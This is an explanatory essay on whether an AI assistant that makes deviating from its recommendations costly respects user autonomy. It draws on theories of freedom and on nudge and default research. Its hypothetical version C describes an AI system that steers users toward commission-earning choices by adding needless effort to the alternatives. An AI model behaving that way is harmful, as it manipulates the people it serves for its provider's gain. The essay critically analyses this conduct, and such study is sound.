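# Does an AI that leaves every option open but makes deviation costly respect autonomy?

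## An assistant that forbids nothing but makes other choices slower

An AI system can steer people without forbidding anything, by making every other choice slower than the one it recommends. Whether this respects autonomy, meaning a person's governing of their own life, depends partly on what freedom is, which political philosophers have long disagreed about. Some hold that a person is free in a choice as long as no one interferes with it. Others hold that a person is free only if no one has an uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

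An imaginary household assistant shows the disagreement on a small scale. It handles ten decisions a day for its user, such as which groceries to order, which electricity tariff to take, which plumber to call and when to see the dentist. For each decision it recommends one option, which the user can accept with one tap. The user can also choose anything else, and the assistant will carry it out just as reliably, but only after six minutes of forms and questions. The user might have to give a reason for turning the recommendation down, type in details the assistant already has, and confirm twice.

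The user has 24 spare minutes a day, enough to turn down four of the ten recommendations. Time for a fifth would have to come out of sleep, work or time with other people, and turning down all ten would take an hour. Yet every option remains available in all ten decisions, so a user who cares mainly about the plumber can choose any plumber in town.

The case has five versions, which differ in how the six minutes came about. In each, the provider is the company or body that runs the assistant and can change how it behaves.

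- Version A: the user asked for the extra effort. Perhaps they kept ordering takeaway late at night and wanted a delay between the impulse and the order.
- Version B: the provider imposed the extra effort for the user's good. Its staff believe that the recommended groceries are healthier and the recommended tariff cheaper, and they want people to think before refusing.
- Version C: the provider imposed the extra effort for profit. It earns a commission whenever a user accepts a recommendation.
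- Version D: there is no extra effort now, and every choice takes one tap. The provider can add the six minutes at any time by changing the software.
- Version E: other choices take six minutes because they always did. Finding a plumber took about that long before the assistant existed, and the assistant has only made its own recommendation quicker.

Versions A, B, C and E look the same on the user's screen. In A the user wanted the delay, while in B and C the provider did. Only the provider's motive separates B from C, and a real company might have both motives at once, or sincerely believe that it acts for its users when its main motive is the commission. Version D is the most comfortable of the five to use, since the user can turn down ten recommendations in ten taps, but its provider is still able to slow the user down, as in B and C.

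In version E, each decision took six minutes before the assistant arrived, and no one has added to that. Ten decisions took an hour, so a person with 24 spare minutes could settle only four without giving something up. With the assistant, the same person can settle all ten. That saving is the usual appeal of such products. *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (2025), which draws on focus groups about AI tools that manage people's privacy for them, treats AI assistants as the epitome of "frictionless design" and attributes the privacy tools' appeal to the time and effort they save. It also describes a worst case, in which large technology companies run the tools with malicious intent and the relief from chores hides a deeper loss of autonomy. Version E involves no such intent, but the gap between one tap and six minutes, which draws the user towards the recommendation, is as wide in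 E as in C.

### Options, defaults and intermediaries

In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) describes a choice by the set of options it contains. Options are mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case, and it is up to the person whether to realize each one. Two ways of doing the same thing count as one option if no difference between them matters to the person or conventionally counts as mattering. Pettit's example is someone who wants to speak out on a topic and can write to a newspaper by letter or by email.

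Applying this test to the assistant gives no quick answer. Hiring a different plumber in one tap and hiring that plumber after six minutes of forms might be the same option for a user with a free afternoon, but the second is plausibly a different and worse option for a user who has already spent the day's 24 minutes.

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. The assistant's recommendation is almost a default, but the user still has to tap, though a provider could easily remove that step. Deviation means choosing something other than what the AI recommends or has preset. An effort cost is the time, attention or trouble that a choice takes, apart from any money. In versions A, B, C and E, the effort cost of each deviation is six minutes, but that figure measures only the time. Six minutes of questions will be more trouble for a user who is tired or reads the language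 poorly than for one who enjoys comparing tariffs.

The assistant is an AI intermediary, an AI system that stands between a person and their options and presents, ranks or carries out choices for them. The term adapts the philosopher Seth Lazar's "algorithmic intermediaries". In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he uses that phrase for the computational systems through which people now deal with one another, including social media, search engines, online marketplaces and generative AI. Some go-betweens only carry things from one side to the other, but the intermediaries that interest Lazar monitor the dealings that pass through them and can alter those dealings as they happen.

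Lazar also foresaw that AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions with other software, might become universal intermediaries between users and everything digital. A person could then get a computer to do things without knowing the steps, or even knowing beforehand that those things were possible. They would rely on the intermediary both to act quickly and to learn what their options are. The household assistant is a more limited case. Its user already knows that other plumbers exist and how to reach them, so we can consider the effect of added effort separately from the effect of ignorance.

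### Two ideas of freedom

The best-known modern statement of freedom as non-interference is Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that, on this view, people are free to the extent that no one interferes with their choices. Interference means deliberately worsening someone's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving or manipulating the chooser. Pettit uses a similarly broad definition that also includes credible threats, but he notes that some writers count only the removal of an option, while others count interference that no one carries out knowingly. If only removal counts, the assistant does not interfere, because every plumber is still on its list, but version E might qualify as interference if unknowing interference counts.

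*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes an AI assistant that refuses on moral grounds to buy meat for its user. Whether the refusal coerces the user depends on whether the user can still buy meat "without much ado", either alone or with the help of another AI that has no such objection. The household assistant never refuses, so the remaining questions are how much effort other choices require and who imposed it.

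Freedom as non-domination starts from a different worry, and its defenders usually introduce it with the example of a kind master's slaves. The master has a legal right to treat his slaves as he pleases and could whip them for no reason, but he is well-meaning and mostly leaves them alone. Anyone who equates freedom with non-interference has to say that these slaves have a good measure of freedom, and certainly more than the slaves of an abusive master. Stranger still, this view implies that a slave who learns to stay on the master's good side becomes freer over time, because the master interferes with him less and less.

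Republicans, meaning those in a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and not members of any modern party, find these conclusions absurd. They agree that the first group of slaves is better off, but deny that it is free, because the master can interfere whenever he wants and no one can stop him. Algernon Sidney's *Discourses* (1698) described a slave as a man who "enjoys all at the will of his Master". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) puts the point in terms of the master's capacity to interfere, not his willingness. On this view, a person is free in a choice only when no one has an uncontrolled power to interfere with it, whether or not that power is used.

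Much of the argument depends on this one example. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020) sets out the reasoning: slavery is a paradigm of unfreedom, so a theory that has to call a lucky slave free must be mistaken. Critics since William Paley in 1785 have replied that the lucky slave lacks only security, because the master's kindness may not last, and that "non-domination" is an obscure name for being safe from interference. Pettit answers that the slave still has a master, even if that master is reliably kind.

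In *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency* (2025), the political theorist Cécile Laborde raises another objection to the example, which is that dependence was not the worst thing enslaved people suffered. Owners treated them as things to buy, sell and kill, and took away their families and their rights. Laborde suggests that talk of benevolent masters may have helped to hide this. So the example can help explain the structure of the household case, but a slow grocery order has none of the gravity of slavery.

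Pettit also gives a present-day example closer in scale. An employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but, at election time, chooses not to, so the worker speaks with the employer's permission. A user in version D is in a somewhat similar position, able to turn down recommendations in one tap only as long as the provider keeps the software as it is. Someone concerned only with interference would find nothing to examine in D, but a republican would ask what, if anything, controls the provider. Hamilton (2025) takes the republican view in *Digital Domination*, arguing that the algorithms behind social media and online advertising give companies a power over users that the users cannot hold to account, whether or not the companies use it.

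Not every delay is wrong on the republican view, for two reasons. Pettit allows that people may need no protection against interference that imposes only "relatively trivial penalties", and a single six-minute delay might be trivial. People also welcome some interference. Hamilton borrows Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to the person who locks the drinks cupboard. Version A is a milder case, and it differs in that the user asked for the obstacle beforehand.

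### Autonomy

Autonomy overlaps with freedom, but a person can have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulative or distorting outside forces. Freedom is usually taken to concern whether a person can act on their desires, and autonomy whether those desires are really theirs. A user who could call any plumber might still call the recommended one out of a habit that the provider cultivated, while a user with very few options might choose among them for thoroughly considered reasons.

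Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes several accounts on which this depends on whether the person endorses the motive. By that standard, a user who would gladly sign up for the delay in version B differs from one who would resent it. Other writers add a condition about the person's situation, so that someone who lives under another's command is not autonomous, even if they entered the arrangement willingly. For these writers, the user's approval is not enough, and the provider's position also matters.

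Recent work on AI gives some reason to look beyond a user's approval. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) concludes that consent on the surface is not evidence of autonomy, because a person who has gradually handed their judgement over to an AI system may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. It focuses on how the decision came about: whether alternatives were genuinely available, whether the reasons were the user's own, and whether the user could disagree. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that having the final say over whether to use something an AI has produced does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out.

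In all five versions, the user of the household assistant keeps the final choice and can disagree. But in versions A, B, C and E, a user with 24 spare minutes in a day has time to disagree only four times. A contented user of version C, who taps ten times a day and has never wondered why the other plumbers take so long, may endorse every tap without knowing about the commission.

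## How small effort costs change what people choose

A company that wants its users to hire a particular plumber can ban the others by taking them off the list, or charge a fee for every booking it did not recommend. It can nudge users by showing its favourite first or ticking the box in advance. Or, like the household assistant, it can require six minutes of forms to book anyone else. Behavioural scientists call this last method sludge, meaning needless effort that keeps people from something they want or have a right to, such as a refund or a state benefit. The word fits versions B and C better than version A, where the user asked for the forms.

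Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" with their 2008 book *Nudge*. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2022) quotes their definition of a nudge as something that alters behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. In their example, putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. Without the requirement that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid, the assistant's forms might count as one, since they forbid nothing and cost no money.

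Spending six minutes to refuse one recommendation may be a small burden. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, value internet users' time at $36 an hour, the average US wage. At that rate, each refusal costs the user $3.60, and refusing all ten recommendations would cost $36 a day, which few people would consider a small amount.

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, defines nudging more strictly, as changing how options are presented without changing the options themselves or their costs and benefits. Time and trouble are costs, so steering people by adding effort, however little, falls outside this definition. A defence of nudging, such as Schmidt's own, therefore does not automatically extend to requiring people to fill in forms or wait.

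Distinguishing nudges from sludge is useful in practice because careful thought weakens a nudge but not necessarily sludge. The philosopher Yashar Saghai, on whose account Parmer builds, holds that a nudge works mainly through quick judgements that use fewer considerations than the person has available, and that the person must be able to resist it easily. Someone who reads every list to the end and weighs each entry would hardly notice which plumber came first. The same person would still weigh the six minutes of forms against the difference between the two plumbers, and would often conclude that the difference was not worth it. Sludge resembles a price in this respect, except that nobody receives the time spent on the forms.

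Schmidt's wording awkwardly implies that version E is not a nudge either, because the assistant has made its own recommendation quicker and so changed the costs of an option. Version E is more like a discount, whereas version C is like a surcharge. Ordinary defaults raise the same problem, since overriding one takes some effort, if only a click. Thaler and Sunstein's condition handles these cases better because ease and cheapness are matters of degree.

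### Why a few minutes matter

Small amounts of effort change what people choose partly because many preferences are weak. A user who slightly prefers another plumber to the one an AI recommends will refuse the recommendation if that takes one tap but accept it if refusing takes six minutes, and both choices are sensible. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment with 2,354 desktop internet users, nearly all of whom did most of their searching on Google. Offering Google users $1 to switch to Microsoft's Bing for two weeks brought Bing's share among them to 31%. Offering $10 brought it to 64%, but $25 brought it only to 74%. A little effort or money can therefore redirect people who are nearly indifferent, but it has much less effect on those with strong preferences.

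People who do care may still put off the effort. They have to spend the six minutes now, while the benefit of a better electricity tariff is spread over the following year, and tomorrow seems just as good a time to do it. A user can reason this way every evening and stay on the recommended tariff for years without ever deciding to. Staying with whatever is already in place, whether from postponement, indifference or forgetting, is called inertia.

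Forgetting mattered a good deal in the search engine experiment. Allcott and colleagues offered one group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Of the 81% who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. Among those who stayed, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the cost of switching itself was close to zero, but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive, meaning that they would not switch even if they strongly wanted the alternative.

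The household assistant, by contrast, raises the question ten times a day. Its user is less likely to forget that there is a choice, so the forms themselves probably account for more of the effect on what the user chooses.

People may also read a default as advice. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call this endorsement. They also discuss ease, since keeping the default takes less effort than changing it, and endowment, a tendency to treat the default as something one already has, so that giving it up feels like a loss. An earlier experiment they cite found that defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them. The assistant endorses an option explicitly by recommending it. A user in version C who learns about the commission might start refusing recommendations they used to accept, even though the forms are the same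 length as before.

### Defaults and extra clicks

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each compared an opt-out arrangement, where an option takes effect unless the person objects, with an opt-in arrangement, where the person has to ask for it. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices vary). In the studies of yes-or-no choices, preselecting an option raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points.

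The results varied widely, however. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two went the other way. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one default that backfired, in which people who were sent a colonoscopy appointment by post, with a fixed date and time, attended less often than people who had to arrange their own.

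To find out why the effects differed, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly each study's design involved endorsement, ease and endowment. Endorsement and endowment went with larger effects, but ease did not. The result for ease is weak evidence against the influence of small differences in effort, because the coders' ratings were rough. Jachimowicz and colleagues also point out that the studies hardly varied the effort of opting out, so the analysis had little to detect. Governments do vary it. Chile at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement, which takes more effort.

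Farronato and colleagues directly varied effort by small amounts. They had 563 US internet users install a browser extension that displayed cookie banners, the notices that ask users whether a website may track them. The extension chose at random among several designs. The neutral design let users accept or reject all cookies with one click, while others put one of those two options behind a "settings" button. Where it could, the extension passed the user's choice on to the website, so the choices had real consequences. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as they liked for a week. The table shows that week's results, with changes in percentage points from the neutral banner.

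| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| Rejecting takes an extra click | up 5 | down 9 | no clear change |
| Accepting takes an extra click | down 43 | up 9 | up 30 |
| "Accept all" moved to the top | up 4 | no clear change | down 4 |

On the assigned websites, the extra click had a larger effect on rejections, cutting them by 17.8 points, or about three quarters. Greying out the other buttons did not noticeably add to the effect of putting "accept all" at the top.

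Users spent about seven seconds on a neutral banner. Going through the settings took over 50% longer, which added around four seconds, roughly a ninetieth of what the assistant requires. We can't simply scale the effect up, since most people care less about cookies on one website than about who repairs their boiler. Frequent requests didn't seem to wear people down, as users who saw a banner as often as every ten minutes chose much like those who saw one at most once an hour. That may not hold for requests that take six minutes.

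When accepting cookies took an extra click, users in ordinary browsing most often closed the banner without choosing, which left the decision to the website's default. More than half of the participants believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, but most US websites treat it as acceptance. A user who abandons the assistant's forms halfway could likewise accept its recommendation without meaning to, if the recommendation then took effect.

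Far more is at stake when people must complete the forms to get an income. Researchers call the work of finding out about a public benefit, applying for it and keeping it "administrative burden". In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices. Disability benefits remained available on the same terms, but applying became harder. The number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, and the effects were largest for applicants with moderately severe conditions and those with little education. The same obstacle can exclude some people and only annoy others, a difference that a figure such as "six minutes" doesn't show.

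Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results, can be compared with version E. In early 2026, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen recruited more than 1,000 people and observed them for two weeks. They explain in ProMarket that a browser extension removed the summaries for a random subset of participants. According to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*, when a summary appeared, clicks on the ordinary search results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%, while users' experience of searching did not improve. Google had left the other websites available, with no forms to fill in, and had only added a quicker option.

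Clicking through to a website differs somewhat from overriding a recommendation, because a summary may answer the question completely. Still, the experiment suggests that an AI system can draw people away from alternatives without making those alternatives slower to reach.

### The dispute over the average nudge

Journals tend to publish experiments that worked, so the published record may exaggerate how easily people can be steered. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that adjusts for unpublished unfavourable results, and the average fell to 0.04. A second team, using a different correction, estimated it at −0.01.

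Complete records of trials also point to smaller effects. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the results of 126 randomized trials, covering 23 million people, from two US organizations that design nudges for government. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that these nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) combined 269 meta-analyses that covered incentives and other methods as well as nudges. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction.

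Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes these corrections, tracing their near-zero averages to an assumption that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive, and most of these are small. A bell curve centred near zero fits that pattern only if many negative results are missing, so the correction implies that researchers left them unpublished. But the pattern would look much the same if most nudges had slight positive effects, a few had large ones and hardly any backfired. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. An alternative analysis on the same blog, which drops the bell curve and considers only positive results, gives an average of 0.37, with a wide margin of error from 0.14 to 0.60. Because it excludes negative results, this average cannot show how often a new nudge would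 fail or backfire.

Data Colada, another blog on research methods, rejects both the original average and the corrected ones because they pool studies too different for an average to mean anything. This objection seems right here, since a reminder letter about taxes and a six-minute form have little in common except that neither forbids anything. When Maier and colleagues looked at types of nudge separately, they found strong evidence against an average effect for those that only provide information. For nudges that alter the structure of a decision, such as defaults and changes in effort, the evidence was inconclusive, with an estimate of 0.12 and a plausible range from zero to 0.43.

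So the dispute gives good reason to doubt that any given nudge will work, but much less reason to doubt that added effort deters people. The cookie experiment also used random assignment to measure the effect of friction, and Farronato and colleagues registered their plans in advance. A provider with enough users doesn't need to rely on averages anyway, because it can try several versions of a form and keep the one that produces the most acceptances.

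### Agreement and inertia look alike

Suppose two users of the household assistant each receive 100 recommendations over ten days. Anna agrees with 80 of them and cares enough about the other 20 to fill in the forms. Ben agrees with only 50. He strongly prefers something else in another 20 cases and fills in the forms. In the remaining 30, he would like something slightly different, but not enough to spend six minutes refusing, so he accepts. The provider records an 80% acceptance rate for both. If refusing took one tap, Anna's rate would stay at 80% and Ben's would drop to 50%.

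The limit of 24 spare minutes makes acceptance even harder to interpret. It allows only four refusals a day, so someone who disagreed every time could still have an acceptance rate of 60%. But a high rate is no evidence of steering either. On the neutral cookie banner, where rejecting was just as easy, 61% of choices were to accept everything.

One way to tell agreement from inertia is to remove the default and make people choose. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default and 42% agreed when they had to opt in. When there was no default and everyone had to choose, 79% agreed, which is close to the rate in the opt-out group. The low rate in the opt-in group evidently reflected the default more than any reluctance to donate.

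What people say they want depends on what they know, and they may know little about the alternatives. When Allcott and colleagues required Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. But among users who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they then had to choose without payment. Most of those who kept it said Bing was better than they had expected. Similarly, a user who has always accepted the assistant's choice of plumber may sincerely prefer that plumber because they have never tried another.

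A provider that assigns defaults at random can learn how many people its recommendation moves, though not which individuals they are. For example, an assistant might recommend plumber A to a random half of its users and plumber B to the other half. If 80% hire A when the assistant recommends A, and 30% hire A when it recommends B, then about 30% want A regardless, 20% want B regardless and 50% go along with either recommendation.

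This calculation leaves out people who react against a recommendation. Haggag and Paci (2014), in *Default Tips*, used data on over 13 million New York taxi rides, where the tips suggested on the payment screen depended on which car a passenger happened to get. Higher suggestions led to larger tips overall, but they also led more passengers to leave no tip by card.

In *Defaults and Decisions*, Donkor (2026) compared 8.6 million taxi tips with preferences measured separately, in a survey that asked people about tipping without suggesting amounts. He distinguishes the effort of entering a different tip from the discomfort of paying an amount other than the one that seems right. He estimates that 84% of people's adherence to the suggested tips came from the two acting together, and that neither was enough alone. If entering another amount took no effort, the suggestions would therefore lose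 most of their influence. He had earlier valued the trouble of working out a tip at around 90 cents (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2021).

The suggestions did not seem to change what passengers wanted. Donkor's estimates of their preferences stayed roughly the same when the suggested amounts changed, so passengers may tap "20%" mainly because there is no convenient 15% button. He calculates that adding one to a menu of 20%, 25% and 30% would give passengers 69% of the possible gain while reducing tip revenue by 5.4%.

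Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, applies the same idea to personalized recommendations. He establishes each participant's preferences before an algorithm recommends anything, so he can judge each choice by those preferences. An acceptance rate would instead count every accepted recommendation as a success. Participants chose options that better fit their earlier preferences when the algorithm served only their interests.

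The most direct test for the household assistant would be to let a random selection of users refuse with one tap and keep the forms for everyone else. If the first group accepted 50% of recommendations and the second 80%, the forms would account for 30 of every 80 acceptances in the second group. The provider could run this test with a small change to its software, but users could not, and they would see the results only if the provider published them.

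## Whether a costly option is still an open one

People who equate freedom with non-interference disagree about what it takes to close an option. On a strict version of their view, an option closes only when someone makes it impossible. The household assistant's user can still hire any plumber in town, even if choosing a different one takes six minutes of forms, so on this version the user might count as entirely free. On a wider version, options can be more or less open, and the forms make hiring another plumber a less open option than it could be.

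### The strict view

The philosopher Hillel Steiner defends the strict version. He defines a person as unfree to do something if and only if another person's act makes it impossible (quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*). Ian Carter's *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007) illustrates a similar view with a neighbour's garden wall. Carter is unfree to enter the garden if the wall is three metres high and he can't climb it however hard he tries, but free to enter if it is two metres high and he can scramble over with a huge effort. He would also be free to enter if the neighbour offered to open a door in the wall in return for Carter's next three years' salary.

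By this standard, the assistant's user is free to hire any plumber and even to refuse all ten recommendations in a day, whether or not they want to. Steiner argues in *Individual Liberty* that liberty has to cover actions a person has no desire to perform, since people could otherwise free themselves by giving up their desires, a difficulty that Berlin also raised. Longer forms would eventually prevent the user from refusing all ten. If each refusal took six hours, they could make only four in a day.

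The main argument for the strict view compares threats with offers. Carter, following Steiner, points out that both work by reversing a person's preference between doing something and not doing it. Offering a driver $10,000 to leave a parking space empty normally has more effect than threatening a $10 fine for using it. If the fine took away the freedom to park there, the offer would too, but few liberals think offering people money makes them less free. The assistant's provider could likewise pay users $5 for every recommendation they accept. If six minutes of a user's time are worth $3.60, the payment should deter refusals at least as well as the forms do.

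Schmidt gives another argument for the strict view in his thesis, *Freedom and its Distribution* (2013), which predates his work on nudging. If someone does something, it seems obvious that they were free to do it. The strict view is consistent with this, but some rival views are not. The philosopher Stanley Benn, for example, treats an option as closed once it is too unattractive to be worth considering, which implies that anyone who chose it anyway did something they were not free to do. It is also hard to say how unattractive an option must be to count as closed. Schmidt imagines a man with strong body odour sitting down next to him on his favourite park bench, and asks how bad the smell would have to be before he was no longer free to sit there. It is similarly hard to say how long a form must be before people are no longer free to choose the option that requires it.

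David Miller gives the best-known example on the other side. One man is in a cage ten feet square. Another stands in a square of the same size marked on the ground, knowing that someone will shoot him moments after he steps out. On the strict view, the second man is free to leave his square. Miller and Kristján Kristjánsson avoid this conclusion by counting any obstacle, however small, as a constraint on freedom if someone is morally responsible for it. Schmidt objects that, in Kristjánsson's version, specific freedoms have no degrees, so a monopolist's 50p price rise restricts customers' freedom as much as a £100,000 rise. A six-second form and a six-hour form would also count as equal restrictions.

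### Counting options together

Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer answer Miller's example differently. The man in the marked square can step out of it, and he can be alive in an hour, but he can't do both. The threat rules out the combination while leaving each part possible. In an everyday example from Garnett's *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (2022), someone might be free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but may not be free to go to both if they are far apart in opposite directions.

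Carter therefore measures a person's overall freedom by the sets of actions they can perform together. A person who can do x, y or z, but only one of them, has three such sets. A person who can do any combination of them has seven: each action alone, three pairs and all three together. The second person is freer, although both are free to do each action. Steiner does not measure freedom this way, and holds that threats do not diminish liberty at all.

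The same method applies to the assistant. Each of the ten daily decisions can be treated as a two-way choice between accepting the recommendation and choosing something else, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns for the day. A user with 24 spare minutes has time for any of these patterns if refusing takes one tap, but for at most four refusals if each one requires a form.

| Refusals in a day | Number of patterns | Spare minutes left |
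|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 45 | 12 |
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 210 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | 638 | None, and more time must come from elsewhere |

The first five rows add up to 386 patterns, or 38% of the total. More than half of these use up all the user's spare time. The user could still follow one of the other 638 patterns by skipping some sleep or leaving work early, but then they couldn't do everything else they had planned for the day.

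No single option disappears. Without the forms, hiring a different plumber and accepting the recommended one each appear in 512 of the 1,024 patterns. With the forms, hiring a different plumber appears in 130 of the remaining patterns and accepting the recommended one in 256. Carter similarly distinguishes violence that prevents an action, which removes every combination containing that action, from a threat, which removes only some of them. A threat removes none if it is a bluff, but the user has to complete the forms before the other plumber comes.

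The number of patterns a user can follow depends heavily on how long the forms take. If each refusal took three minutes, eight would fit into the spare time and 1,013 patterns would remain. At 12 minutes, only two would fit, leaving 56. A user with a free hour could follow any of the 1,024 patterns even with the six-minute forms, so the same software restricts busy people more than people with free time.

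Money affects freedom in a similar way. Carter explains that someone who can afford one airline ticket is free to fly, but only in combinations of actions that include paying for the ticket, so they can't also spend that money on something else. For the assistant's user, every combination that includes hiring a different plumber also includes six minutes of forms. One difference is that a person can sometimes earn more money but can't add minutes to the day.

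These figures also depend on what counts as an option. If each decision offers three alternatives to the recommendation instead of one, there are just over a million patterns, and 20,686 of them (2%) fit into 24 minutes. The simpler count gave 38%, although the forms and the user's day are the same. The percentage therefore means little, but the forms do remove combinations, and longer forms remove more of them.

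The count also gives a change of yoghurt as much weight as a change of electricity tariff. Schmidt thinks a measure of overall freedom should reflect the value of the options as well as their number. Carter replies to this kind of objection that freedom has value as such, partly because people can't predict what they will want. A user who is happy with all ten recommendations today may have reason to keep the other patterns available for next year. Carter accepts that people can reasonably prefer fewer options sometimes, such as when choosing in a hurry between 66 brands of toothpaste. Many of the assistant's decisions are of this kind, which may be why people would want such an assistant.

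### Doors that are hard to open

Freedom as non-interference is usually pictured as a set of doors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes liberty on this view as a matter of how many doors are open to a person. The image comes from Berlin, and it suits the strict view well if every door is either open or locked. But Berlin did not limit it to those two cases, and wrote in a footnote to his lecture that the extent of a person's freedom depends partly on how easy or difficult each possibility is to realize. Pettit reads him as also covering doors that are jammed or concealed.

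The assistant's forms are like a jammed door, which opens with enough pushing. A provider could also hide the refusal button at the bottom of a long menu, which is like concealing the door. Carter would treat these cases differently from Berlin. He asks whether a person who tried their best would fail because of what others had done. Someone locked in a room who had to guess a 200-digit code would almost certainly fail, so withholding the code makes them unfree to leave. But someone who wrongly believes an unlocked door is locked would succeed if they tried. By this test, the hidden button leaves refusal open as long as a determined user would find it.

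The wider view fits ordinary speech better, since most people would say that a shop with a jammed door was less open than the one beside it. Its weakness is that almost everything is difficult to some degree. Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), partly addresses this by asking who caused the difficulty. Being unable to jump ten feet in the air is no loss of political freedom, because coercion implies "the deliberate interference of other human beings". He applies the same test to poverty. A man who can't afford bread lacks freedom as well as money if other people have arranged things so that he can't. Whether we call him unfree therefore depends on our theory of why he is poor. A shortage of time raises the same issue, since the user may have only 24 spare minutes because they work long shifts or because they like watching television.

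Berlin's word "deliberate" suggests that carelessness can't make people unfree. *The Meaning and Value of Freedom* finds a broader position in his work, in which the unintended effects of human action can also make people unfree. An unjust economy can make people unfree to obtain food even if no one meant it to, while a famine with purely natural causes makes them unable to obtain it but not unfree. On the broader reading, a provider that made refusals slow through bad design would also have reduced its users' freedom.

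### Prevention and coercion

Both versions describe which options a person has, but not whether the person acts freely in choosing one. Carter's example is a robber who demands "your money or your life". The victim is free to hand over the money and free to refuse and face the consequences, but a victim who hands it over does not do so freely.

According to Felix Oppenheim, people act unfreely when they act from fear of a sanction, which hardly describes someone who accepts a recommendation in order to avoid a tedious form. Serena Olsaretti asks instead whether people act as they do because they have no acceptable alternative. Refusing is probably an acceptable alternative the first time in a day, when the user loses only six minutes, but it might not be the fifth time, when the user would lose sleep.

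Garnett argues that freedom from prevention and freedom from coercion are separate goods, and that a theory of non-interference needs both. In his main example, A implants a chip in B's heart that can kill B at the press of a button, and uses it to make B obey. After five years the chip breaks without anyone noticing, and B goes on obeying for another five. Once the chip fails, nothing prevents B from disobeying and surviving, so on the strict view B is free. Garnett finds this implausible because B is as much under A's will as before.

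A fault in the assistant could have a similar effect. Suppose the forms stop appearing, but a notice still warns that other choices take six minutes. A user who believes the notice and keeps accepting has all 1,024 patterns available without knowing it. Garnett's reasoning applies only weakly, since a warning about paperwork does not force anyone to comply as a threat of death does. "Coercion" also seems too strong a word for the forms themselves, at least while the user can spare the time for the decisions they care about most.

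Still, Garnett's distinction captures a difference between versions C and E that the count of patterns misses, since the same 386 patterns fit into the user's day in both. In C, the forms are there because the provider wants the user to accept. In E, the six minutes serve no one's purpose, so a user who puts up with them is not giving in to anyone.

In a related case about manipulation, A secretly uses a chip in B's brain to strengthen B's desire for whichever option A prefers. He argues that B's options stay the same, because wanting one thing does not prevent a person from choosing another. An assistant that gradually changed its user's tastes in food would also leave the number of available patterns unchanged, however successful it was.

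### Compared with what?

We can count the patterns available today without comparing them with anything, but we need a comparison to say that someone has reduced their number. Schmidt discusses another of Miller's examples that shows the difficulty. Miller has been giving his neighbour free homegrown tomatoes. One week he is short of cash and asks for 20p. The neighbour can no longer have the tomatoes and keep the 20p, so one pattern has disappeared. Miller thinks it absurd to say that he has limited his neighbour's freedom.

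Version E raises the same problem in reverse. In one sense the plumbers it does not recommend have become harder to choose, because choosing one now takes six minutes longer than accepting the recommendation, whereas before there was no difference. But the user can still do everything they could do before, and 386 of the 1,024 complete patterns now fit into their spare time, whereas none did when every decision took six minutes.

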